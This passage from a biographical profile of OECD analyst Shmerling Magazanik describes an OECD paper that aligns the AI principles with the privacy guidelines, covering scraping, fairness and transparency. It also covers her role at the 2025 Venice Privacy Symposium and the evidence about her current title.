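One example is scraping, the automated copying of personal data from websites to train generative AI. Regulators were paying more attention to it, but the OECD found little discussion of practical ways to make it comply with the OECD privacy guidelines.

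To bring the two groups together, the paper matches the OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, to its older privacy guidelines. For each of the five values-based AI principles, it identifies related privacy rules and areas where the two groups should coordinate. Fairness, for instance, corresponds to several privacy principles, according to *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, an OECD blog post that also credits Shmerling Magazanik as a contributor. These principles include limits on data collection and later use, a stated purpose for collection, and accurate data.

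The comparison is useful because the two groups often use the same word for different things. AI specialists usually discuss fairness in terms of results, such as whether a system treats men and women equally. In privacy law, fairness also concerns how an organisation obtained and handled the data. A recruitment system could give equal results for men and women and still be unfair under privacy law if its developer had collected applicants' details without telling them.

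"Transparency" is similarly ambiguous. Privacy lawyers mainly use it to mean telling people how an organisation uses their data, which people need to know to give informed consent. AI developers may use it to mean publishing a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it works. A company could publish an excellent model card without telling people that it used their data.

Some of the conflicts are about more than vocabulary, and better communication between specialists will not solve them by itself. According to the blog post, it can be impossible to tell people in advance how an AI developer might use their data, and hard for them to have the data corrected or deleted. The OECD sees promise in privacy-enhancing technologies, but according to the post they are "not foolproof".

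The paper also reports that privacy regulators had already issued guidance on how existing privacy law applies to AI and had taken enforcement action, including over generative AI. A developer may therefore have legal duties even before a country passes a separate AI law. The OECD wanted regulators to coordinate more closely and called itself "a key forum" for this. It has an interest in saying so, but it also has long-standing standards on privacy and AI. It left the more concrete proposals to the expert group.

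Shmerling Magazanik had a smaller role in another OECD report, which partly covers the administration of justice. The acknowledgements list her among the many colleagues who reviewed and commented on it.

### Cooperation between privacy regulators

In May 2025 she took part in the Privacy Symposium in Venice. According to her biography in the symposium's programme, she led work on cooperation between privacy regulators and on health data governance. She also worked on implementing the OECD's standards on AI, data access and digital security. The work on cooperation between regulators continues her work at the Israeli regulator.

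Her panel, on the afternoon of 13 May, was about enforcing privacy law across borders. The programme listed officials from the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees the EU's own institutions), the Dutch and Canadian privacy regulators and the US Department of Justice, along with industry experts. They were to discuss why regulators who face the same problems so often work alone, and how they could work together. The programme does not show whether Shmerling Magazanik chaired the panel or spoke on it, and it does not record what she said.

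In 2007 the OECD adopted a recommendation on cooperation between countries in enforcing privacy law. OECD (2023) reviewed whether the recommendation still met regulators' needs and found its principles solid, but identified several gaps and challenges in practice. According to the OECD's summary, the review left open whether the OECD should issue more guidance or revise the recommendation.

### Current position

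Shmerling Magazanik was a senior policy analyst at the OECD for privacy, data governance and digital security in May 2025, according to the Venice programme, which is the latest firmly dated evidence of her post. She probably still held the post in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

Other pages give different titles. The IAPP page lists her as a policy analyst at the OECD, but the old biography below still says she runs the institute. "Policy analyst" may be an earlier grade or a shorter form of the title. The Milken Innovation Center also lists her as the institute's managing director, which is out of date. The Future of Privacy Forum describes her senior fellowship in the past tense.
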